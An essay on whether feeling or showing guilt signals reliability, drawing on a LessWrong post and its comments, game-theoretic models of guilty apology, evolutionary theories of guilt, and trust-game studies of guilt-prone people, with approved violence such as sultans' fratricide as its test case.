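# Whether guilt signals trustworthiness, and what the absence of remorse for approved violence shows

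## The argument and the terms it uses

Guilt is a painful feeling of having done wrong, usually with an urge to confess, repair the harm or accept punishment. Remorse is guilt about one particular past act, felt or shown to others. People judge others by both. A criminal who seems sorry may get a shorter sentence, and someone who hurts people and seems not to mind looks dangerous. One explanation is that guilt works as a guarantee, because a person who will suffer for cheating has less reason to cheat, so anyone who can see the guilt has grounds for trust. People often seem to feel little guilt over violence that their own side expects of them, yet their side can depend on some of them. These cases challenge a conclusion that seems to follow from the explanation, that a person without remorse is unreliable.

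### A lawyer, an angel and a sultan

Both the theory and the problem with it appear in a blog post and its comments. Scott Alexander (2011), writing as Yvain on the rationality forum LessWrong, asked in *Guilt: Another Gift Nobody Wants* why guilt evolved. A creature that mostly behaved well, but cheated without guilt whenever cheating benefited it, would avoid much misery and never lose standing by confessing.

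The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides had proposed that guilt readjusts the weight a person gives to the welfare of others. For example, someone who keeps food from a sister and then watches her fall ill feels terrible and shares next time. Alexander thought this explanation was incomplete. A man who murders his brother for a throne and gets it has made no miscalculation to correct, yet he may well feel guilty. Guilty people also punish themselves and tell others about it, and survivors of accidents feel guilty about deaths they could not have prevented.

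His own answer is a parable. A client needs a lawyer for a lucrative case in a state where malpractice is legal. One candidate, Mr. Dewey, has a rat-sized angel on his shoulder who carries an electric cattle prod. She gives him a jolt or two when he swears and shocks him for days when he swindles someone. He hates the shocks but cannot get rid of her. He is the ideal hire for the client because no swindle could bring in enough to make up for the shocks. The client can rely on Dewey's dislike of pain without believing that he is a good man.

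Dewey's rival, Ms. Wolfram, buys a plastic angel, glues it to her shoulder and wins just as much business. Human guilt can be faked too, since nobody else can see it directly. Then Dewey overcharges a customer, and people find him whipping himself in the town square because his angel, who has lost her prod, is making him do it. Wolfram could copy that too, but the pain of a whipping after every swindle would outweigh the money she made. Dewey's whipping is a costly signal, a display that is informative because imitating it would hurt dishonest people more than it would benefit them. Game theorists have modeled when such displays succeed.

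Alexander extended the idea to guilt without wrongdoing. Suppose that killing a brother and hiding it would bring a gain of X, and that suspicion and punishment would bring a loss of Y. Someone who is certain to suffer an amount between X and Y whenever a brother dies in doubtful circumstances has no motive for murder. His neighbours know this and do not accuse him, so he suffers less than if they had punished him. Survivors should then feel guiltier if they were alone with the dead person or stood to inherit, and others should distrust a survivor who feels no guilt. As far as Alexander knew, nobody had tested any of this.

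The parable leaves open which acts the angel counts as wrong. Suppose she has no objection to swindling people from the next town. Her prod then protects only local clients, and a neighbour who watches Dewey cheat an outsider without guilt learns nothing about how he treats neighbours. Several commenters raised this gap, mostly through examples of kings and massacres.

The commenter rwallace thought that people who commit atrocities feel little guilt while their own circle approves and they seem safe. Once a wider society has them in its power, they often feel a great deal, apparently sincerely. On this view, approval matters more than profit. A man who secretly commits a lucrative crime is likely to feel guilty, while a gang member whose friends know of the crime and approve is much less likely to. Eugine_Nier said more bluntly that, to the perpetrator, a crime his circle approves of is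 not really a crime. Someone who helps to massacre a rival tribe has no need to display guilt at home, only before other tribes that might join forces against his own.

Vladimir_M raised the case of the early Ottoman sultans, who killed their brothers on taking the throne to forestall usurpers. Vladimir_M had never heard them described as tormented by it, in contrast to Alexander's guilty fratricide. The case is thin evidence about what any sultan felt in private, and Vladimir_M offered it only as a data point. Another commenter, atucker, did not think it disproved the argument, because someone who does what everyone expects of him has no need to feel guilty and could still be trustworthy. But wedrifid doubted that "trustworthy" means the same thing for a ruler who has all the power and whose subjects cannot easily leave. Such a ruler needs his subjects to trust that he will kill anyone who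 becomes a threat.

Alexander conceded that rwallace's observations sounded more like support for Tooby and Cosmides, and that he might not have thought the matter through. He may have conceded too much, because if guilt exists to reassure partners, people should feel less of it when no partner needs reassuring. Eugine_Nier made roughly the same point.

### The reply in four steps

Put together, the remarks of atucker, rwallace and Eugine_Nier make an argument that none of them wrote out in full:

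1. People feel guilt when they break rules that their own group upholds.
2. Approved violence, meaning violence that the agent's own group, law or superiors permit or expect, breaks no such rule.
3. So reliable people feel little guilt over approved violence, just as unreliable people do.
4. So the absence of guilt over approved violence does not separate reliable people from unreliable ones.

The conclusion is only that the sultans' calm does not count against them, which is not enough to clear them. On this view, the likelihood ratio is close to one. This ratio is the probability of an observation if the agent is reliable, divided by its probability if the agent is not.

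Step 2 may be false, even though it looks true by definition, because people live under several sets of rules at once. A soldier's orders may permit what his religion forbids, and a regime may command acts it would never make public. *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (Bennett, 1974) quotes a speech in which Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, praised his generals for the murder of the Jews, calling it a glorious page of their history that nobody was ever to write. His demand for secrecy suggests he knew that the killing broke some other rule. Evidence that people who kill with permission commonly hide it, or seek pardon from another authority, would weaken step 2.

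Research on soldiers could undermine step 3 without undermining the conclusion. If many dependable soldiers suffer lasting guilt over lawful killing, then it is false that reliable people feel little guilt over it. But if undependable soldiers suffered just as much, an observer still could not judge dependability from calm. The argument would fail if guilt over approved killing were more common among people who keep their promises than among people who don't. Guilt-proneness, which psychologists measure by questionnaire, is a lasting tendency to expect and feel guilt over one's own wrongdoing. It could produce that difference if it extended to permitted acts as well as forbidden ones.

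Steps 1 and 4 are harder to test, because "guilt" and "reliable" each cover more than one thing.

### Guilt, shame and regret

Psychologists usually distinguish guilt from shame by what the feeling is about. "I did something bad" expresses guilt, and "I am a bad person" expresses shame. *When style meets strategy* (2026) repeats this formula but warns that the two overlap. Singh and Bhushan (2025), in *Understanding shame, guilt, embarrassment and pride*, a review of 23 studies, associate guilt with repair and shame with hiding or withdrawal. They also cite a study of 720 drink-drivers that failed to find the distinction, so people who report guilt may be describing shame.

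The psychologist Sznycer (2019), in *Forms and Functions of the Self-Conscious Emotions*, argues that shame protects people from losing value in the eyes of others, whereas guilt corrects them for giving too little weight to someone they value, even if nobody else finds out. Someone who would feel shame but no guilt over an affair, he writes, might have the affair and conceal it. So a partner who worries about unwatched conduct should look for guilt. The difference matters for approved violence. When a group approves of a killing, nobody whose opinion counts thinks less of the killer, so the grounds for shame disappear almost automatically. In experiments in the United States, India and Israel, the shame people expected to feel over an act closely tracked how much less local audiences would think of someone who did it. Sznycer had no such data for guilt.

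If he is right, step 1 is wrong as stated, because harm to a valued person triggers guilt, rather than the breaking of a rule. Landers, Sznycer and Durkee (2024), in *Are self-conscious emotions about the self?*, tested this view on 853 online participants in the United States and India. It did better than an older theory that guilt arises when people attribute a bad outcome to something about themselves that they can control. The study compared the view only with that older theory, so the claim about group rules still stands, though less securely than before.

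Sznycer's theory also predicts calm after most killing in war, because enemies are usually people whom the killer does not value. He holds that guilt follows accidental harm more than deliberate harm, since a deliberate injury may reflect how little the person who inflicts it values the victim. The two accounts make different predictions about victims who matter to the killer. Sznycer's standard example of a valued person is a sibling, so his theory predicts that a sultan who killed his brothers would have felt guilty whatever custom allowed, unless their rivalry had already made him stop valuing them.

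Regret is a wider term. A person can regret an outcome without believing that anyone did wrong, as a surgeon may when a patient dies after a faultless operation. But regret and guilt are hard to separate, because people also report guilt where they find no fault. *Rationalizing Indirect Guilt* describes people who feel guilty for harm they caused even though they think they acted rationally and without mistake. Survivor's guilt is similar. These cases are also evidence against step 1, and they mean that a soldier who feels guilty about a killing may not think it was wrong.

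### Rule-keeping and restraint

In the comment thread, "trustworthy" means little more than predictable, but many philosophers would require more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* sets out Annette Baier's view that trust relies on another person's goodwill, so a failure of trust is a betrayal and not just a disappointment. The entry gives the example of an employer who treats the women on his staff reasonably well only because he wants them around to daydream about. He is reliable, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew his motive. Dewey's angel secures the same kind of reliability. "Reliable" is the better word for this argument, because a disposition to feel guilt is supposed to show what a person will do, whatever his motives.

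Reliability covers two dispositions, and a person can have one without the other. Rule-keeping reliability is the disposition to keep promises and obey the rules in force, even when breaking them would benefit the person. Restraint beyond the rules is the disposition to avoid harming people even when the rules permit it.

In Bennett's account, Himmler was reliable to his colleagues but showed his victims no restraint. He served the regime well and acted on principles he sincerely held, even though he suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which his physician attributed to a divided mind. If the physician was right, Himmler's distress did not restrain him, which is a problem for anyone who treats distress as a sign of restraint.

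Huckleberry Finn is the reverse case. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck helps his friend Jim escape from slavery, but believes, like everyone around him, that this is stealing from Jim's owner. He resolves to hand Jim over, but when two slave-hunters ask about the man on his raft, he cannot bring himself to do it and tells them the man is white. Afterwards he feels low because he believes he has done wrong. His guilt followed his society's rule, as described in step 1, but he protected Jim out of sympathy, not principle. A slaveholder would have been right to consider Huck unreliable. Philosophers have disputed Bennett's reading of the novel, and a fictional example can show only that this combination of guilt and sympathy makes sense.

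Oskar Schindler shows that someone willing to break rules for his own gain may also break them to protect others. According to the Holocaust Encyclopedia's *Oskar Schindler*, he was an opportunist, a spy and a Nazi Party member who came to occupied Kraków to get rich, and he helped more than a thousand Jews to survive. The encyclopedia also reports that he used his contacts among German officials first to enrich himself and get around the occupiers' regulations, and later to shield the forced labourers in his factory. The novelist Thomas Keneally, quoted by the Jewish Virtual Library, lists his tools as "bribery, black marketeering and lies", which a strict rule-follower could not have used.

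Step 4 is strongest for rule-keeping, because a man's calm about permitted killing is little evidence of whether he will break a prohibition. The step is weaker for restraint beyond the rules. That restraint depends on whether permission is enough for him to act, and his calm may be some evidence of whether it is.

### Reliable towards whom?

Trust generally takes the form "A trusts B to do X", a formula from the political theorist Russell Hardin that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. The question of whether a sultan was trustworthy is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who trusted him and to do what. The philosopher Nancy Nyquist Potter likewise distinguishes trustworthiness within certain relationships from trustworthiness towards everyone, and atucker's defence of the sultans requires only that they were trustworthy within certain relationships.

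The sultan's allies share his code and expected the killings, so they can infer little from his calm afterwards about whether he will pay his troops or honour an appointment. Visible torment might even worry them if it suggested he would hesitate next time.

His subjects have more to fear, and wedrifid had their position in mind. They want him to obey the rules, but he can also change them, so a reputation for obeying the old rules is limited comfort.

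A brother, or anyone else who should be killed under the rules, is in danger from people who follow them. He can rely only on someone whose restraint goes beyond the rules, and a killer's calm over earlier victims is some evidence that the killer lacks it. Eugine_Nier's neighbouring tribes are in a similar position, though the threat to them is less direct. They have to decide whether to join forces against the killers, and the code that made the massacre acceptable may not protect them either.

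## How guilt can make a promise or an apology believable

Mr. Dewey's new client has to judge whether Dewey will steal his money before he hands it over. The customer Dewey overcharged has already lost money and has to decide whether to come back. Both rely on Dewey's guilt. In *The Evolution of Guilt*, the philosopher of science O'Connor (2016) argued that guilt can benefit the person who feels it both before and after bad behaviour. The two cases need separate treatment because a promise depends on guilt that nobody has felt yet, while the person receiving an apology can see the guilt, or thinks he can.

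### Expected guilt and the gain from cheating

Suppose a client is deciding whether to hire a lawyer. If he doesn't, they each get 1 point. If he hires her and she is honest, they each get 2. If she cheats, she gets 3 and he gets 0. A lawyer who feels no guilt will cheat once hired, because 3 is more than 2. The client can predict this, so he doesn't hire her, and they each get 1 point instead of 2. This is a commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from a promise that one of them will later have reason to break.

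Now suppose that cheating causes the lawyer guilt worth *g* points. Cheating then brings her 3 − *g* and honesty brings her 2, so she stays honest if *g* is greater than 1. In general, people keep a promise when the guilt they expect from breaking it exceeds the gain. A client who knows that her *g* is 1.5 will hire her, and she will earn 2. Her guilt stops her from cheating to earn 3, but a client who knew she felt no guilt would not have hired her at all. She also doesn't lose the 1.5 points, because she feels guilt only if she cheats.

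The same condition limits what guilt can secure. If a bigger case raises the gain from cheating to 2 points, this lawyer will cheat and feel bad afterwards. Someone who feels real guilt can therefore still be a bad risk when the stakes are high. A man who murders his brother for a throne and then suffers for it may be an example.

The economist Robert Frank developed this idea into a general theory in *Passions within Reason* (1988). As Ramsey and Deem summarise it in *Empathy and the Evolutionary Emergence of Guilt*, emotions such as love, envy and guilt hold people to arrangements that a strictly selfish person would abandon. These emotions make cheating less attractive, and people also seek out partners who seem disposed to feel them. Others had come close to this theory earlier. The biologist Robert Trivers speculated in 1971 that guilt spread because it makes cheating less attractive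 (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, *The evolutionary advantage of guilt*, 2025). The economist Jack Hirshleifer argued in 1987 that emotions can guarantee threats as well as promises. For example, it is dangerous to rob a man whose anger will drive him to ruinous revenge, even if revenge would do him no good.

All this assumes that the client knows how guilty the lawyer would feel. If he knows only what share of lawyers are prone to guilt, hiring one at random is better than doing without only when that share is more than half, because he gets 2 points from an honest lawyer and 0 from a cheat. But as long as clients keep hiring, the guiltless lawyers earn 3 points and the others 2, so guilt that nobody can detect helps the client but leaves the lawyer who feels it worse off. If people copy whoever does well, or if the successful have more children, the guiltless will multiply until clients stop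 hiring lawyers.

Guilt can benefit a person even when others cannot see it, if cheating would have been a mistake even for the cheat. Rosenstock and O'Connor (2018), in *When It's Good to Feel Bad*, describe two hunters who have agreed to hunt a stag. Each does best by staying with the hunt as long as the other does, but a passing hare may tempt one of them away, and guilt at the thought of leaving can keep him there. Guilt can also stop a person from committing a theft for which his neighbours would have punished him. In these cases guilt makes up for short-sightedness. Frank's problem is harder because in his cases cheating really would benefit the cheat.

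### Why a promise needs a sign that is hard to fake

In a single deal, a costly signal like Dewey's whipping is hard to find. Being hired raises an honest lawyer's earnings from 1 to 2, and a cheat's from 1 to 3. The cheat would therefore give up as many as 2 points for a display that won over the client, and the honest lawyer no more than 1, so the cheat would accept any sacrifice that the honest lawyer would.

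A hard-to-fake sign gets around this difficulty because people without the underlying trait cannot easily produce it, however much they want to. If only guilt-prone lawyers blushed at the suggestion of a swindle, a client could look for the blush, and a cheat's greater eagerness for the job would not help her. Frank's account relies on such signs. In what he called the sincere-manner pathway, emotions come with involuntary facial expressions that others use to choose partners. He also described a reputation pathway, in which people who consistently resist strong temptations to cheat become known for it and receive more offers.

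Ramsey and Deem think neither pathway adequately explains guilt. Researchers have found little evidence that guilt has a typical facial expression or posture, as some other social emotions do. This is a serious problem for the sincere-manner pathway, at least in its simple form. Ramsey and Deem think a modified version could work if a sincere sign doesn't have to be an involuntary bodily change. For instance, it might be hard to confess unprompted, or to spend months patiently repairing the harm, without feeling guilty.

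Ramsey and Deem object to the reputation pathway because neighbours can see whether a man keeps his word, but not whether guilt, sympathy or fear made him keep it. Any of the three can bring him the benefits of a good reputation, so those benefits don't explain why guilt in particular would evolve. They add that keeping track of many people's changing reputations takes a mind already shaped by complex social life, which is part of what the theory was supposed to explain.

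The complaint about motives matters for the history of guilt, but it matters less to the client, who is happy with an honest lawyer whatever her motives. But it does make remorse weaker evidence. A client who has watched a lawyer turn down a hundred chances to steal learns little more from seeing her look guilty. Visible guilt is most useful when there is no such record, or when a good one has just been broken.

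### The apology game

Rosenstock and O'Connor's model is about players who break a record of cooperation. Two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. In each round, both get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma because a player always gets more in a single round by defecting, whatever the other does, but both get more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. After each round the game continues with probability *n*, so an encounter lasts 1/(1 − *n*) rounds on average, or 20 rounds if *n* is 0.95.

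Players also have a small probability, *a*, of defecting by mistake when they mean to cooperate, or the reverse. Rosenstock and O'Connor imagine partners who regularly share meat until one of them, unusually hungry, keeps a kill to himself. If the other retaliates, the first retaliates in turn, and a single lapse ends a good partnership, though an apology can prevent this.

The model has five strategies:

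- Unconditional cooperators always cooperate.
- Unconditional defectors always defect.
- Grim triggers cooperate until the partner defects, and then defect for the rest of the encounter.
- Guilt-prone players act like grim triggers, but they apologise when they defect and go back to cooperating with anyone who apologises to them.
- Fakers always defect and always apologise.

An apology from a guilt-prone player always convinces, while a faker's convinces with probability *p*. Apologising costs guilt-prone players *c* and fakers *d*. Rosenstock and O'Connor state that *c* ≥ *d*, but this looks like a slip. They explain that they use two costs because people who really feel guilty may convince others at a lower cost, which requires *d* to be larger. They also set *d* above *c* in their later simulations. The appendix doesn't settle the matter, because they use a single cost for both types there.

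A simplified example with no further random errors shows why the same sacrifice of points can deter one type of player from apologising and not the other. Two guilt-prone players are in an encounter with *n* = 0.95, so they can expect 19 further rounds. One of them has just defected by accident. If she does not apologise, both will defect from now on and she will collect 1 point a round. If she apologises and her partner forgives her, she will collect 2. Her apology is therefore worth 19 extra points, and she should be willing to give up anything up to that amount to make it.

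A faker in her position gains much less from being forgiven. He defects again in the next round and gets 3 points instead of 1. That round takes place with probability 0.95, so his apology is worth at most 1.9 points to him, and he then has to make another. An apology that requires giving up between 1.9 and 19 points therefore deters only fakers. Ms. Wolfram faces the same calculation when she considers whipping herself in the town square after every swindle.

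The gap depends on how long the partners expect to deal with each other:

| Probability of another round | Average rounds | Most a faker would pay | Most an honest player would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 1.6 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 1.9 | 19 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.98 | 99 |

With an average of two rounds, no level of sacrifice separates them. This is the lawyer's difficulty again. Displays that require a sacrifice work among people who expect to go on living together, but not between strangers who will soon part.

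#### When the guilt-prone can hold their own

Rosenstock and O'Connor wanted to know when guilt-proneness is evolutionarily stable, meaning that a few players with another strategy cannot spread through a population that has it. This condition is easier to meet than the one in the example. If every fake apology succeeds, a faker among guilt-prone players earns 3 − *c* in each round, while the guilt-prone players earn 2 from each other, so the faker does worse when *c* exceeds 1. If *c* is 1.5, over 20 rounds a guilt-prone player can expect 40 points, a faker 30 and an unconditional defector 22.

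If fakes sometimes fail, the required cost drops steeply. Without random errors, the payoff formulas in the appendix reduce to a short condition, with both types paying the same cost:

1 + *c* > 2(1 − *n*) / (1 − *np*)

At *n* = 0.95, the cost of an apology must exceed 1 to keep fakers from invading if fake apologies always succeed, about 0.68 if they succeed 99 per cent of the time, and only about 0.03 if they succeed 95 per cent of the time. Below roughly 94.7 per cent, fakers cannot invade even if apologies cost nothing. The required cost falls so steeply because a faker has to deceive his partner every round, and a guilt-prone player who sees through one apology never cooperates with him again.

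At *p* = 0.95, a convincing apology is only about 1.05 times as probable from a guilt-prone player as from a faker, so a single one is nearly worthless as evidence. The community can still rely on apologies because it tests them repeatedly and remembers every failure. An unconvincing apology proves that the player is a faker, since guilt-prone players never give one. This holds only if sincere people always convince, and in life many do not.

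Unconditional defection is always stable, so guilt-proneness may fail to get started even in conditions where it could last. The grim trigger is also stable if apologizing lowers the apologizer's payoff. Unconditional cooperation is never stable, because defectors exploit it. To see how easily guilt-proneness gets started, Rosenstock and O'Connor simulated 10,000 populations with random starting mixtures of cooperators, defectors, guilt-prone players and fakers, and let successful strategies spread. Every population ended up either all guilt-prone or all defecting.

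With *n* at 0.95 and an error rate of 1 per cent, the guilt-prone won most often at a cost of 0.4 if fakes succeeded 95 per cent of the time, and at a cost of 0.2 if they succeeded 90 per cent of the time. When fakes succeeded less often, any cost reduced the chances of the guilt-prone, because they hardly needed the protection it gave. Raising the cost for fakers alone always helped the guilt-prone. When Rosenstock and O'Connor added grim triggers, these helped the guilt-prone by punishing defectors and fakers if the cost of apology was low, but displaced them if it was high. They concluded that guilty apology does best when its cost is low and people are fairly good at reading each other.

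The conclusion supports a mixture of the two kinds of signal. People need to suffer less to prove their guilt when guilt is harder to fake. Rosenstock and O'Connor cite a 2015 paper by Simon Huttegger, Justin Bruner and Kevin Zollman that found the same trade-off for costly signals in general.

The model is less informative about guilt as a feeling. Rosenstock and O'Connor use "guilt-prone" to name a pattern of behaviour, which they define to include both apologising and forgiving. Forgiving strategies that involve no apology can also stop a feud, such as retaliating only after two defections in a row. Rosenstock and O'Connor accept this, but argue that guilt can be one solution among several, just as long necks are one of the ways giraffes could have evolved to get food. They offer the model as a set of conditions for judging fuller histories of guilt, and don't claim that it is one itself.

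It also leaves out harm that people approve of. In the appendix, guilt-prone players give up some of their payoff to apologize every time they defect. This includes retaliating against someone who has defected in every round, which few people feel they owe an apology for.

### Guilt as self-punishment

The computer scientists Luís Moniz Pereira and The Anh Han, with Tom Lenaerts and other colleagues, have modelled guilt that hurts whether or not anyone receives an apology. Each agent keeps a count of its own wrongs. When the count reaches the agent's guilt threshold, the agent accepts a loss to lower the count, either by apologising or by punishing itself, and may also change its behaviour. *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals* explains that the apology need not benefit the offended party. An agent with an infinite threshold never feels guilt, and an agent with a threshold of zero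 feels it after a single wrong.

In a model that Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues published in 2017, the simplest kind of guilt failed. Defectors who felt no guilt exploited agents who felt guilty after every defection and then switched to cooperating. Guilt survived only if it was what the modellers call social, meaning that an agent felt guilty towards a partner only if the partner also felt guilty about its own wrongs. Dewey's angel shocks him whoever his victim is, so defectors in these simulations would have exploited him too, unless she first checked that the victim also had an angel.

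Checking takes effort, which the newest version of the model counts as lost points. *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt*, a 2023 preprint by Cimpeanu and colleagues, derives the conditions under which social guilt has the advantage over its rivals. In a ten-round game where an agent loses 1 point by cooperating and the partner gains 2, the pain of guilt has to equal between 1 and 9 points if checking takes no points. The lower limit is the lawyer's condition again, because if guilt hurts less than cooperating does, the agent is better off cheating and feeling guilty. Above the upper limit, guilt hurts more than the restored cooperation is worth. If checking takes half a point a round, the range shrinks to between about 1.06 and 3.5, and if it takes a full point, no level of guilt meets the conditions.

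In populations where every agent could meet every other, social guilt did best when the pain of guilt was set close to the bottom of its range. More painful guilt let guiltless defectors back in. The guilt-prone agents in this model start by defecting and then repent, so when guilt is very painful they do worse than agents who cooperate from the start and have nothing to repent. These cooperators gradually replace the guilt-prone agents, but they never retaliate, so defectors then take over.

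The outcome changed when agents interacted only with their neighbours. Cimpeanu and colleagues placed 900 agents on a grid, where each interacted with its four nearest neighbours, and 1,000 agents on networks in which a few hubs had many links. Guilt-prone agents and cooperators formed clusters, so defectors could exploit only those at the edges. On the grid, when cooperation brought a small benefit and checking a partner's feelings reduced payoffs only slightly, social guilt dominated for guilt penalties from about 1 to 8. On the networks with hubs, when cooperation brought larger benefits, even guilt that ignored the partner's feelings became common.

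No agent in these models can display guilt without suffering it, so the models leave out the fakers who concern Rosenstock and O'Connor. They do add a reason why guilt might depend on whom a person has harmed. In a large, shifting population, feeling guilt towards everyone puts a person at a disadvantage, but feeling it towards those who would feel it in return is beneficial. People who keep the same neighbours can be less selective without losing out.

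### Rival explanations

In Tooby and Cosmides's theory, guilt readjusts the weight a person gives to someone else's welfare, which requires no audience. In *Guilt*, Alexander objects with the case of a man who murders his brother for a throne and gets it. This is a good objection to a theory on which guilt follows bad results. It is weaker against Sznycer's version, since the new king may have undervalued his brother however well things turned out. Confession and public penance are harder for the theory to explain, because a person can resolve to share food with his sister next time without telling the village or whipping himself in public.

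Some evidence suggests that guilt affects behavior even in private. Dolan (2025), in *New study across 20 countries suggests guilt, not shame, motivates generosity*, reported that people were more generous when they knew their choices could harm others. The effect appeared to come from guilt, not from worry about what others would think. This is evidence against the view that guilt only serves to manage one's reputation. It does not help us choose between recalibration and commitment, because the client who hires Dewey also wants Dewey's guilt to work when nobody is looking.

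The philosophers Richard Joyce and Scott James describe guilt as a system of self-punishment that keeps people from breaking rules. Ramsey and Deem reply that older emotions, such as sympathy and fear, were already available for selection to act on, and that guilt carries risks, including depression and self-loathing. They mainly object that such theories, like Frank's, concentrate on guilt before the act. Confessing left a person vulnerable to the group, which might well have exploited him or punished him severely, so a theory of guilt has to explain why the group so often forgave him.

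Ramsey and Deem explain forgiveness by empathy, which they think is much older than guilt because simple forms of it occur in many animals. People who see an offender's guilt feel some of the pain themselves and want it to stop, and they can stop it by taking the offender back. As evidence that displays of guilt soften people, Ramsey and Deem cite research on trials, where remorse makes a conviction more likely but the sentence lighter. If they are right, forgiveness may have little to do with whether the offender is reliable. A faker who looked miserable enough would also be forgiven, and the apology game shows that this would ruin the forgivers. Empathy can explain why people began to forgive, but something else has to explain why they were not ruined.

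The philosopher Kurth, in *An Evolutionary Account of Guilt?*, doubts that guilt is an adaptation. He thinks the argument from empathy fits shame at least as well. Shame seems to have evolved from the submissive displays of low-ranking animals, and it probably appeared before guilt. If people already forgave those who looked ashamed, there was little selection pressure for a second painful emotion that did the same job. The courtroom evidence is also ambiguous, because the mock jurors read invented transcripts in which the defendant apologised, wept, or stood with downcast eyes and a trembling voice, and some of that behaviour looks more like shame than guilt.

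Kurth thinks people learn guilt. He suggests that gossip and scolding kept order in small communities but became less effective as societies grew, and that guilt, taught in childhood, partly replaced them. As evidence, he cites guilt's lack of a distinctive expression, its lack of a clear forerunner in other primates, and some small-scale cultures that have no word for it. The missing word is weak evidence, since people can feel emotions they cannot name. The other two points are stronger, but they show only that guilt lacks the usual marks of an adaptation.

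If Kurth is right, Frank's history of guilt is wrong, but guilt could still make promises believable. Rosenstock and O'Connor point out that their conditions hold whether guilt spread through genes or culture. Whether Dewey was born with his sense of guilt or learned it at school should matter to a client only if it affects whether Dewey can get rid of it. It might, because a feeling that one group taught may be easier for another group to unteach.

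### What the theories predict about approved violence

Nearly all of these theories predict that a man will feel calm after killing an armed stranger if his own group approves and he never expects to deal with the stranger's people. No ally needs an apology, the killer did not value the victim, and nobody taught him to regret such an act. Observing calm in that situation therefore cannot show which theory is right, though the theories make different predictions about other cases.

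One case on which the theories differ is a sultan who kills his brother with his court's approval. In commitment theory and the apology game, guilt depends on the sultan's partners. If they expected the killing, they keep cooperating with him, so he would give something up by apologizing and regain nothing. In recalibration theory, guilt depends on how much he valued his brother, whatever his court approved. Joyce and James tie guilt to the thought that one deserves punishment, so for them it depends on the sultan's own judgement. Ramsey and Deem deliberately leave open whether guilt follows a breach of the group's norms or of norms the person values himself, so their theory makes no firm prediction. On Kurth's view, guilt depends on what the sultan's teachers told him about brothers.

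The apology game depends most on how much the players expect to deal with each other in the future. Killers gain nothing by showing remorse to enemies they will never meet again. If the two peoples later have to share a town or a market, they can expect many further rounds, and an apology for the old killings may benefit both greatly. So the model predicts that displays of remorse for approved violence will increase when former enemies have to live together, even if nobody's view of the killings has changed. People who feel no remorse would also have a motive to fake it, so under the model the other side has good reason to ask for some sacrifice along with the apology.

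In Cimpeanu and colleagues' model, social guilt depends on the victim's conduct. They argue that guilt makes sense towards a partner who is not trying to harm you, or who is but feels guilty about it. In war, this implies that soldiers would feel more guilt over harming a prisoner or an unarmed villager than an enemy who was shooting, even if their orders covered all three equally. Such a difference is inconsistent with the argument that approval removes guilt, so finding it among soldiers would count against step 1, which ties guilt to the group's rules.

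Commitment theory is the hardest to apply because it supports two opposite predictions. Allies have no use for a fighter's guilt over killings they ordered, and may avoid a fighter who feels it. This suggests that guilt should follow the rules of the people whose trust is worth having, so approved violence should not cause it. But guilt makes a promise believable only if the person cannot turn it off. Someone who stops feeling guilty as soon as his friends approve can easily escape any promise by finding friends who approve of breaking it. A partner worried about that would prefer someone who feels guilty even when others approve, and would have to accept that this person will sometimes feel guilty after a lawful killing.

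If most human guilt does not adjust easily to the rules in force, people who keep their promises should also suffer more than others over approved violence, and the four-step argument would fail. If it does adjust easily, reliable and unreliable people should be equally calm about such violence.

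## Whether people who feel guilt easily behave more reliably

The models of guilt assume that some people feel it more readily than others, that these people cheat less, and that their partners can recognise them. Psychologists and economists have tested each assumption, usually one at a time. Some studies measure guilt-proneness, which is a lasting trait. Others measure the guilt someone feels after a particular act, or the guilt they show to others. A client considering a lawyer wants to know how prone she is to guilt, but he can see only the guilt she shows.

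### How researchers measure guilt-proneness

Questionnaires on guilt-proneness describe misdeeds and ask people how they would react to having done them. In *Who Is Trustworthy?*, Levine, Bitterly and colleagues (2018) used three of these questionnaires in six studies of trust. One was the Guilt and Shame Proneness scale (GASP), which has four items on each of four reactions. Thinking badly of what one did and wanting to repair it count as guilt, while thinking badly of oneself and withdrawing from others count as shame. In one guilt item, people imagine they have secretly committed a felony and rate from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to feel remorse about breaking the law. The GP-5 is a shorter questionnaire, with four guilt items from the GASP and one about breaking the photocopier at work and leaving without telling anyone.

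The GASP's guilt items concern wrongs that nobody else knows about, so they are relevant to a client who worries about what his lawyer does unwatched. The third questionnaire, the Test of Self-Conscious Affect (TOSCA-3), includes accidents and lapses such as hitting an animal with a car or missing lunch with a friend. People rate several reactions to each event separately, so the same person can score high on both guilt and shame, and many do. In the fourth study, the correlation between the two scores was 0.55, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

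Levine and colleagues' participants had little reason to lie on these questionnaires, because nobody would hire them based on their answers. A job applicant would have a reason to lie and could easily guess which answers look good. The scores can therefore show whether the trait goes with honest conduct, but they don't give the client a sign that is hard to fake.

None of these sample items involves harm that a person's own group approves of. Someone with a high score expects to feel guilty about crimes, damage and neglect, but the score does not measure how they would feel about killing under orders.

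### What guilt-prone people do when someone trusts them

Most of the six studies used a version of the trust game. In the first study, one player had a dollar and could keep it or pass it to a second player. If passed, the dollar grew to $2.50, and the second player could either keep everything or return half. All 401 participants, recruited online in the United States, played the second role. Their partner was fictitious and always passed the dollar.

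The third study tested honesty more directly. Each of 399 participants knew that a jar held an even amount of money and had to tell a partner whether the amount was odd or even. The partner could rely on the message or give up some money to check it. Participants earned more if they lied and their partner relied on the message.

Guilt-prone people behaved better in both games and in three other studies that offered a similar choice:

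| Study | Participants | Questionnaire | Trustworthy choice | Low guilt-proneness | High guilt-proneness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 401 | GASP | Return half the money | 36% | 65% |
| 2 | 139 | GP-5 | Return half the lottery tickets | 35% | 54% |
| 3 | 399 | GP-5 | Tell the truth | 57% | 82% |
| 4 | about 300 | TOSCA-3 | Return half the lottery tickets | 33% | 52% |
| 6 | 552 | GP-5 | Return half in the trust game | 52% | 73% |

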